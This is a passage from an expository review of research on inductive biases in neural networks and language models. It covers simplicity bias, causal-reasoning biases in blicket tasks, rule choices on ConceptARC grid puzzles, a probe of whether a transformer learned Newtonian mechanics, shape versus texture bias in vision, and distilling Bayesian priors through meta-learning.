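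The trend doesn't prove that the models prefer simple rules. They might have identified the complicated ones correctly and then made mistakes in applying them. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, separated these possibilities by giving GPT-4 examples that fit two rules. Each example was a string of five to seven zeros and ones with a label. The simple rule copied the first digit, and the complex one took the majority of three digits elsewhere in the string. With the second, fourth and fifth digits as the three, a prompt could look like this:

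| String | First digit | Majority of the three | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10100 | 1 | 0 | ? |

When the examples fit both rules, GPT-4 usually followed the first digit. When they fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority, so it could at least partly learn the complex rule. This is an ambiguous-training test within a prompt, but the simple rule also used the most prominent digit in the string. Repeating the test with a rule that copies the fourth digit would help distinguish a preference for simplicity from a habit of looking at the beginning.

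### Simplicity without human text

Neural networks can prefer simple rules without learning anything from people. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) first gave an untrained network random weights and recorded whether it answered 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. They repeated this 100 million times, with new random weights each time. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign the answers, so if all were equally likely, the same assignment would practically never appear twice.

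Some simple assignments came up again and again. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity K of an assignment by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular assignment f fell exponentially as its complexity rose, roughly within the limit

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with K, and in the networks with the strongest bias these two effects nearly cancelled out. A randomly weighted network was therefore about as likely to produce a very simple assignment as a very complex one, even though complex assignments are vastly more numerous.

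Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings and tested them on the rest. The networks usually generalized well when the target was simple. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among all the assignments that fitted the training strings, did no better than guessing, like the learner who gave every sequence of emerald colours an equal prior.

This bias toward simple functions depends on the network's design. In networks with one kind of artificial neuron, choosing larger random starting weights weakened the bias and made generalization on simple targets much worse, but it had almost no effect in networks with another common kind.

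These networks had a plainer design than transformers, but Deora and colleagues found a preference for simplicity in small transformers too. They trained the transformers on random sequences from two kinds of source. In an order-1 source, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it, and in an order-3 source it depends on the previous three. An order-3 rule can also describe any sequence from an order-1 source, but when given a sequence from an order-1 source, the transformers made predictions from the last symbol alone.

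Bayes' rule explains why a good predictor would do this. For a long sequence X of T symbols, drawn from an alphabet of V, the log probability that sources of order s would produce X is approximately

log P(X | s) ≈ fit − ½ × Vˢ(V − 1) × log T

The fit is the log probability of the sequence under the order-s source that matches it best, and Vˢ(V − 1) is the number of probabilities needed to describe a source. With two symbols, an order-1 source needs two and an order-3 source needs eight. For a sequence of 100 symbols, the extra six reduce the probability by a factor of 100³, or a million. An order-3 source will fit the sequence a little better by chance, but rarely by enough to make up for that.

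When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 sequences, the transformers no longer preferred simple rules within a prompt. Given an order-1 sequence, they still used the last three symbols. The preference therefore depended on training data that included sequences from simple sources. Human text contains plenty of simple patterns and could teach this preference, but in this experiment randomly generated sequences were enough to teach it.

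Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that such a preference can change during training. One of their tasks used sequences of balls drawn from imaginary urns. A transformer could either memorize the contents of every urn in its training data or estimate any urn's contents from the balls drawn so far. It memorized the urns when there were few and learned to estimate when there were many. For numbers in between, it often estimated first and switched to memorizing as training continued.

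Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted these changes with a Bayesian model that weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is. Memorizing becomes more complex with every urn, but long training provides enough evidence to justify the added complexity. They built a preference for simplicity into their model, so its accurate predictions are indirect evidence that transformers share that preference. Their results also mean that a bias measured at one point in training may be gone later.

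Networks develop a simplicity bias when trained on random data, and sometimes have one before any training, so finding this bias in GPT-4 is weak evidence that it came from people. Which rules a learner treats as simple would be better evidence, because two learners that both prefer short descriptions can still choose different rules if they build those descriptions from different symbols. The language-of-thought model can state "circle or blue, but not both" briefly because it has a symbol for "if and only if". A learner without that symbol needs a longer formula, and GPT-4 failed to find the right rule in all three examples of this kind that Loo and colleagues list.

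### "More than" and "less than"

*Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025) measures complexity by counting operators, which makes "more than half" and "less than half" equally complex. However, people find "less than half" harder. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people took longer to check sentences with "less than" and similar words, and made more mistakes when drawing inferences from them.

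Linguists describe the difference in terms of *monotonicity*. "More than five" is upward monotone because the statement stays true when a region is replaced with one that contains it. For example, "More than five boxes are in Berlin" implies that more than five are in Germany. "Less than five" is downward monotone because the inference runs the other way, from Germany to Berlin. One explanation for the extra difficulty is that "less than" contains a hidden negation.

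Wang gave three models twenty labelled examples and asked whether Alice had "the desired quantity" of some objects. A second version of the question included the rule in plain English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the rule was "more than half" or "less than half"; guessing would score 50%.

| Model | "More", from examples | "Less", from examples | "More", rule stated | "Less", rule stated |
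|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2-65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

The two larger models could apply "less than half" almost as well as "more than half" once they knew the rule. They had more trouble inferring "less than half" from examples, which looks like a bias in learning and not only a difficulty in comparing numbers.

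The wording may have contributed, because "desired quantity" sounds like enough of something and so may suggest that the answer should be yes when there is more. The two OLMo scores below 50% fit this explanation, since a model that had learned nothing would score about 50%, while one that leaned towards "more" would score lower. Replacing the phrase with a nonsense word such as "bnik" would test this. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because the earlier experiments used words people already knew instead of teaching them new ones.

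### One cause or both

One bias in causal reasoning allows a sharper comparison, because it differs between children and adults, and adults write most text. Psychologists study it with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Some machines light up with any one blicket, while others require all the blickets at once.

Suppose object D does nothing by itself, but D and F together turn the machine on. If one blicket is enough, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two, both are blickets. Whether a learner calls D a blicket therefore shows which rule the learner assumes. In earlier experiments, adults tended to assume that one blicket was enough even after seeing evidence that the machine needed two. Four-year-olds more readily inferred that it needed two.

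*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment in text and found that most language models answered like the adults. In another experiment, models ran their own tests on machines with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. They identified the blickets less reliably when the machine needed both than when either was enough, and this gap appeared across model families, sizes and prompts. GPT-4o still had the gap when given the results of an ideal series of tests. A program that always chose the most informative test solved both kinds of machine perfectly.

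Machines that need every blicket are not inherently harder to work out than machines that need only one. If two of four objects are blickets, a learner can identify a machine that needs only one blicket by testing each object alone, and a machine that needs both by leaving out a different object in each test. Either method takes four tests. A learner who always begins with single objects will find the machine that needs both harder to identify, but they may begin that way because they already expect one cause to be enough.

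How long learners explore may reflect the same expectation. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children performed nearly the same number of actions on average whether the machine needed all the blickets (12.45) or only one (12.39). GX-Chen and colleagues found that models tried fewer combinations when one blicket was enough.

They suggest that models absorbed the preference from text written mostly by adults, which would explain why the models match adults but not children. But single sufficient causes may also be more common in the situations that people write about, so a model could have learned the preference from facts about the world. The experiments included neither a control without pretraining nor a comparison of models before and after post-training, so they can't show where the preference came from.

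GX-Chen and colleagues weakened the preference without retraining. They had a model propose many different hypotheses, removed duplicates, gave the rest equal weight, and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. This substantially reduced the gap between the two kinds of machine. The models could evidently propose that both objects are needed, but without this procedure they gave that hypothesis too little weight.

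Adults' preference also weakens when they run the tests themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults tested four objects in any combination, while another 102 each watched a replay of one person's tests. On machines that needed two objects, 69% of those who ran tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Six models ran their own tests on the same machines. The table shows how often each learner identified both the objects and the rule.

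| Learner | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults doing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Each model had only 24 trials per rule, consisting of six arrangements of objects shown four times each. The differences between models are still large. Most models had a wider gap between the rules than adults did, while GPT-5 had almost none. If pretraining on adults' writing creates this preference, whatever distinguishes GPT-5 from the weaker models can largely overcome it. Samiei and colleagues did not test which part of GPT-5's training or design was responsible.

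Models largely lack other human habits in causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than twenty models with 48 university students on problems where two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm. If the alarm rings on a windy night, there is less reason to suspect an intruder than on a still night. Psychologists call this inference *explaining away*, and people do too little of it. They also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, even when the problem describes the causes as independent.

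Dettki and colleagues measured explaining away as how much the judged probability of one cause drops when the other is known to be present. If each cause always sets off the alarm, nothing else can, and each has a 50% chance of being present, then once the alarm sounds, the probability of an intruder falls from 100% on a still night to 50% on a windy one. The students' estimates fell by only about 10 points. Most models showed a much larger drop, and most also treated the two causes as independent. A few made the human mistake of linking them.

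To compare how people and models understood the problems, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause produces the effect, and b is the probability that an unmentioned cause does. For most models, the best-fitting strengths were higher and b was lower than for the students. These models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, while the students seemed to allow for others.

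These problems described the causal rule in words, whereas learners had to discover it in the blicket machine tasks, so a model could resemble people on one kind of task but not the other. Post-training that rewards correct answers could also have removed humanlike mistakes that the models would have made straight after pretraining.

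## Cases where models choose generalizations people would not

A model may solve a problem with a rule that few people would think of, so accuracy can hide a difference in bias. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by asking models to explain their answers to coloured-grid puzzles.

### The grid puzzles

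The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many rules fit two or three pairs, so a puzzle has a single right answer only for solvers who share certain assumptions. Chollet chose assumptions that he thought people are born with or acquire early. For example, people see objects in a grid, and they prefer a simple combination of basic ideas to a complicated one.

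Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote an easier collection around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. Beger and colleagues gave these tasks to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models read each grid as a table of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes:

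- **Correct and intended:** the rule fits the example pairs and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the example pairs in some other way.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the example pairs.

On the first attempt, o3 completed 77.1% of the grids correctly, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People in the earlier ConceptARC study, who saw the grids as coloured images, completed 73.0%. The table compares the rules behind correct grids. It uses runs where the models could also write and run Python code, which slightly lowered their scores.

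| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

The human percentages leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too vague to sort. People also explained only the grids they had solved, so the rules behind their mistakes are unknown. For o3, 52% of the rules behind wrong grids were correct but unintended, meaning that they fitted every example but led to a different answer from the designers' on the new grid.

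A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but the stated rules matched the finished grids in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When they ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, its rules fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of those tasks. The overall proportion of rules in each class barely changed between runs, so the percentages describe a general tendency better than they predict what a model will do on a particular puzzle.

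### Sorting shapes by colour code

In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid, and one participant described it in almost those words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the example pairs but produced the wrong test grid.

Such a coincidence can easily happen, as an invented grid with four shapes shows:

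| Position | Colour and digit | Cells | Removed by the human rule | Removed by Gemini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Blue, 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yellow, 4 | 6 | No | No |
| Third | Green, 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Bottom | Red, 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

If the bottom shape were brown (digit 9), the human rule would still remove it, but Gemini's rule would remove the green shape, because green's digit, 3, comes before 9. The digits were arbitrary color labels, so their order had nothing to do with the picture.

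The people saw colours, so they could not have noticed the order of the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given tables of digits might take the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They defend the comparison by pointing out that other researchers had used scores on these same tables as evidence of humanlike abstraction. That is a good reply to claims about high scores, but finding out whether the models lack a human bias would require people and models to choose between the same rules.

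The researchers also gave the models images. We can estimate from their published percentages how often o3 stated each kind of rule across all 480 tasks when run with a medium amount of reasoning.

| What o3 received | Intended rules | Unintended rules | Unintended share of rules that fit the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 55% | 28% | 34% |
| Digits, with Python | 57% | 29% | 33% |
| Images | 30% | 6% | 16% |
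| Images, with Python | 40% | 19% | 32% |

When o3 could not run Python, the unintended share was about half as large for images as for digits, which suggests that the input format explains many of the unintended rules. With Python, the share for images rose again, perhaps because image-processing code can turn a picture back into a table of numbers. The comparison between images and digits is imperfect because o3 misread many of the images, and the puzzles it could still follow may have been those with the most obvious rules. Working from images without Python, it completed only 5.6% of the grids, though it stated the intended rule for 30% of them.

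In a smaller test, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the public ARC puzzles with the ten digits that stand for colours replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". This would make no difference to someone looking at the colours, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read.

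Researchers have tested later models on harder versions of the puzzles, but nobody has classified those models' rules in the same way. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts and tested eight models with downloadable weights. Each puzzle had three example pairs and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

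In some of those failures, the model may have found the right rule but misapplied it. A solver that always found the rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would complete all ten only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, without any human text, and its results suggest that three examples are often not enough to determine the rule. The network solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle and in 58% when given 24, a higher share than any of the pretrained models achieved with three.

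### Whether "unintended" means gerrymandered

Some unintended rules express nearly the same idea as the intended one in different terms. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini wrote that a magenta cell should turn black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Most people would say the cell is outside the shape. Gemini's version is longer, but it resembles a mathematical definition of "outside" and would work on many other grids.

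Other rules use a feature that correlates with the right one. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, but Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest fraction of the rectangle around it. A shape that lies under others has cells missing, so Claude's rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle. It would fail if a sparse shape, such as a thin cross, were on top of the stack.

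Rules with a separate case for each example come closest to gerrymandered predicates. In one puzzle, o3 chose the final shape based on the number of coloured cells in each example, instead of using the grey template that determined it. GPT-4's long lists of features in the "wudsy" experiment were also rules of this kind.

Gemini's sorting rule is harder to classify. It groups shapes in a way that no one looking at the colours would find natural, but computer programs routinely put numbers in ascending order and break ties by a second number. In Goodman's terms, the predicate is well entrenched among people who write code. The model may therefore have applied a human habit to a problem where people use a different one. Nobody has tested this explanation, but human text does reflect many ways of generalizing, and the form of a problem can affect which one a model applies.

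People also miss the intended rule, often in the same way as one another. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave up to 75 ARC puzzles to each of 220 people online and looked for wrong grids that at least five people submitted. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer on their first attempt, but three wrong answers were more common in total. Human inductive biases therefore include whatever led people to those wrong answers, as well as the bias the designers had in mind.

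An "unintended" rule is therefore one that differs from the designers' solution, which Moskvichev and colleagues based on their own intuitions about human concepts. For most puzzles, that solution is probably also the one people choose, since 91% of the human rules that could be sorted were the intended ones. A more direct test of transfer would check whether models make the same wrong generalizations as people on puzzles like the rotating pattern.

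### A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Grid puzzles test a finished model on problems with an intended answer. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure a model's bias without an intended answer. Its main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of force and motion that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that matches the accuracy of Kepler's predictions would also generalize to new problems the way Newton's laws do.

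They simulated 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of up to ten planets around a star, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It predicted unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then applied what they call an *inductive bias probe*:

1. Choose a theory of what determines the data. In Newtonian mechanics, this is the *state* of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
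2. Invent many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Check whether the copies give similar predictions for inputs with similar states, and different predictions for inputs with different states.

The idea is easiest to see when the outputs are yes or no and there are only a few possible states. Let φ(x) be the state behind an input x, and let m(x) be the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on a randomly chosen dataset. The probe then measures two things:

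respecting state = P[m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

A model that always answered yes would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good result requires both to be high. Because the states of orbits vary continuously, the researchers instead measured how well the predictions for one orbit input could be worked out from those for another. They compared the result with that of an "oracle", a program that received the true state directly.

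After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the transformer often treated orbits with very different states alike and orbits with similar states differently. It could predict positions well but had not developed a bias towards Newtonian states.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its star. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the others poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression* to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Each of five samples produced a different formula.

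| Source | Strength of the force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| First sample | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Second sample | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

The second formula doesn't include distance. An oracle that received the true state and copied the forces from the most similar training examples yielded Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law.

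The transformer probably does not follow these formulas, since symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find for any numbers, including inaccurate predictions with no simple pattern. The change in the formula from sample to sample is more informative, because it suggests that no single law produced the predictions. In this respect the transformer's generalization resembles a gerrymandered one, with different rules for different parts of the data.

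This transformer was trained only on numbers from a simulation, not on human text, so its failure isn't a case of human biases failing to transfer. It does weaken the general argument that predicting data well gives a model the preferences of whatever produced the data.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in records of games of Othello, then fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The network had mainly kept the distinctions that affected which moves could come next. By analogy, a language model might fail to learn a human distinction that rarely changes the next word. Pretraining on moves did help with new tasks, though. After further training, a pretrained transformer could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for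 one that started from random weights.

### Language models and the same forces

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained on human text. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and most of their predictions were poor.

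The inverse-square part of Newton's law would have been enough to solve the problem. In the published example, the first known value is 0.0000291, with the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) and the sun at the origin. The squared distance is about 728 (26.06² + 7.01²), and multiplying it by the known value gives 0.0212. This product should be the same everywhere because the masses don't change. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the missing value should be 0.0212/657, or 0.0000323.

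Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they seem to have learned the law without favouring it when they generalized from examples. This may be a case of learning a human conclusion without the corresponding bias, but no people tried the same task. The prompt left out what the numbers meant and required 450 answers at once, so a physicist might not have recognized the pattern either.

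The way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions may explain part of the orbit transformer's failure. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the tokens for neighbouring intervals started out no more related than any other two. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the trained transformer had learned only roughly which positions were close together. It could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

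Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers with some random noise. They tested which quantities they could read from the networks' internal signals. They recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less accurately, from a transformer given 100 past positions. They recovered the force almost perfectly, and the ellipse less accurately, from one given only the last two positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

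A preference for ellipses is understandable, since Kepler had it too and the transformer with the longer context made more accurate long-range predictions. Whether the transformer with the shorter context would generalize like Newton is unknown, because Liu and colleagues examined only what the networks represent and didn't repeat the fine-tuning tests. Still, limiting a transformer's context changed what it learned from the same orbits, so part of the difference between the Keplerian and Newtonian models came from the network's design.

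### Texture and shape

The best-known earlier mismatch comes from image recognition. In the late 2010s, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs with human labels tended to recognize objects by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. A photograph labelled "cat" usually shows both a cat's outline and its fur, so the label fits either feature. Although people supplied the categories, the labels did not indicate which feature people use.

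The *cue-conflict test* separates the two. It uses images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the standard set of 1,280 images, which covers 16 kinds of object. If a network names the shape in nₛ images and the texture in nₜ, its shape bias is

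shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, favours texture in 70–80% of trials. The test has the same logic as the ambiguous-training tests of grammar, and the early result resembles that of the networks that learned linear rules from child-directed speech. In both cases the data came from people, but the networks relied on a feature that people give less weight.

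Adding language to training can change this preference. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks mostly followed texture, while networks also trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. This may be because descriptions of objects draw attention to parts and outlines more than single labels do. If so, the result is evidence for transfer from text, though networks can also shift towards shape without text. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a shift almost to the human range in networks that learned partly from event data, which emphasize edges. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that imitating the development of human sight during training also leads to shape-based vision.

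However, a higher score may not mean that a network recognizes shape better. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognizing textures. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the conflicting texture from the background also raised the scores of ordinary networks, about as much as training them on images with altered textures did.

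Measured shape bias also depends heavily on which answers the networks are allowed to give. On the standard images, Kim and colleagues found that a group of conventional networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, on average, when they could choose from every category they had learned. Limiting them to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Under the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

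The images may also exaggerate the human preference. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and participants agreed with one another far less about the textures (0.29) than the shapes (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. People may therefore follow shape in these images partly because they can't tell what the texture is. With clearer images that showed only a shape or only a texture, agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The conventional networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in those images, so they could use shape much more often than the original test suggested.

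## Giving networks human priors on purpose through meta-learning

When ordinary training leaves a network with the wrong inductive biases, researchers can try to instill better ones. In *inductive bias distillation*, they write the desired bias as a prior, generate many small learning tasks from it, and train a network on those tasks. The results are relevant to transfer because they show what it takes for data alone to give a network a chosen bias. In some later experiments, a language model writes the tasks, which gives researchers an indirect way to look for human priors in text.

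### How the method works

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, describe three steps:

1. Write the target bias as a Bayesian prior, in the form of a small program that generates possible rules and makes some of them more probable than others.
2. Run the program many times. Each run gives a rule, and the rule gives examples to learn from.
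3. Use meta-learning to train a network on all these tasks, so that it gets better at learning new tasks of the same kind.

The network is exposed to the prior only through examples, which come from probable rules more often than from improbable ones. If most of the rules are simple, a network that has to learn each one from a few examples should do best by favoring simple rules.

For the third step, McCoy and Griffiths used *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of the tasks quickly. In the inner step, a copy of the network learns task i:

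θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L_train,i(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights, and L_train,i is the error on the task's training examples. The gradient ∇L_train,i(θ) gives the rate at which this error rises as each weight increases, α is the size of the step, and θᵢ′ stands for the copy's new weights. The outer step then changes the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L_test,i(θᵢ′)

L_test,i is the copy's error on further examples from the same task, Σᵢ adds these errors over the tasks, and β is the size of the outer step. The gradient ∇_θ measures how changing the starting weights would change the copies' errors after learning. The procedure then discards the copies and begins again with new ones.

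A network that multiplies its input by a single weight w is enough to show both steps. In task A, an input of 1 should give 4, so the right weight is 4. In task B, an input of 2 should give 2, so the right weight is 1. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, and each task has one example, used for both training and testing. The table starts from w = 0 with α = 0.2.

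| Quantity | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting weight | 1 × (0 − 4) = −4 | 2 × (0 − 2) = −4 |
| Copy's weight after the inner step | 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Gradient at the copy's new weight | 1 × (0.8 − 4) = −3.2 | 2 × (1.6 − 2) = −0.8 |
| Change in the copy's weight per unit change in w | 1 − 0.2 × 1² = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 × 2² = 0.2 |
| Product of the last two rows | −2.56 | −0.16 |

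With β = 0.5, the outer step moves w from 0 to 0.5 × (2.56 + 0.16) = 1.36. Further rounds move w towards 3.4.

Ordinary training on the two examples together would instead settle at w = 1.6. That weight is better for a network that will learn nothing more, because its total error is 3.6, compared with 11.7 at MAML's 3.4. But after one inner step on each task, the total error is 1.87 for copies that started at 1.6 and only 0.58 for copies that started at 3.4. The larger input in task B produces larger gradients and therefore faster learning, so MAML can start far from task B's answer and close to task A's.

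McCoy and Griffiths also pretrained a network on their tasks, pooled into one dataset, but this worked much worse than MAML. They describe pretraining's influence on inductive bias as an indirect by-product, which fits the earlier point that next-word prediction doesn't train a network's weights to be easy to fine-tune.

### Formal languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths wrote a prior over *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior builds rules from a few operations, including joining two pieces, choosing between them, repeating a piece, nesting a piece inside itself (AB, AABB, AAABBB) and making separate parts of a string match. It gives rules with fewer operations higher probability. The operations are based on patterns in human language. For example, if A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase,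 ABABAB has the structure of "under the vase on the table in the library".

They sampled 25,000 languages from this prior and used each for one episode of meta-training. They trained an LSTM, the type of recurrent network also used in the grammar experiments, to predict the next symbol. Distillation worked less well with transformers. They then tested the LSTM on 56 languages that were not used in meta-training, giving it between 1 and 10,000 strings from each.

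The 56 languages came from *One model for the learning of language*, in which Yang and Piantadosi (2022) had tested a Bayesian learner that searches for short programs capable of producing the strings it has seen. McCoy and Griffiths scored the network as Yang and Piantadosi had scored their learner:

F = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the learner's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language, and r is the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the learner produces.

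The meta-trained network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner. Without meta-training, the same network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The meta-trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

The network and the Bayesian learner had different priors, however. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4% contained only one string, so a network would have learned very little from them. McCoy and Griffiths therefore chose a different set of operations. The similar scores show that a network can learn about as efficiently as a Bayesian learner with a related preference for simplicity, but not that it acquired that learner's prior.

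Unlike the Bayesian learner, the network is fast enough to train on real text. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words of speech to children from CHILDES, the collection Yedetore and colleagues had also used. With meta-training, its perplexity on new sentences (lower is better) was 19.67, compared with 19.75 without. The benefit was larger when data were scarce. For a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, meta-training reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

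The clearest effects on grammar came in constructions that involve the prior's specific operations. The meta-trained network better handled long chains of phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which use the repetition operation. It also assigned a higher probability to a sentence that repeated the one before it, as the matching operation would suggest. On one broad set of grammar tests, the two networks scored 0.733 and 0.732 after the items about phrase chains were removed.

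McCoy and Griffiths published a journal version in 2025. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on it, argues that the simulations don't support the claim that the network learns English rapidly. The tiny gain on the full 8.5 million words makes that objection plausible. But a prior should matter most when data are scarce, and the gains were much larger with less text.

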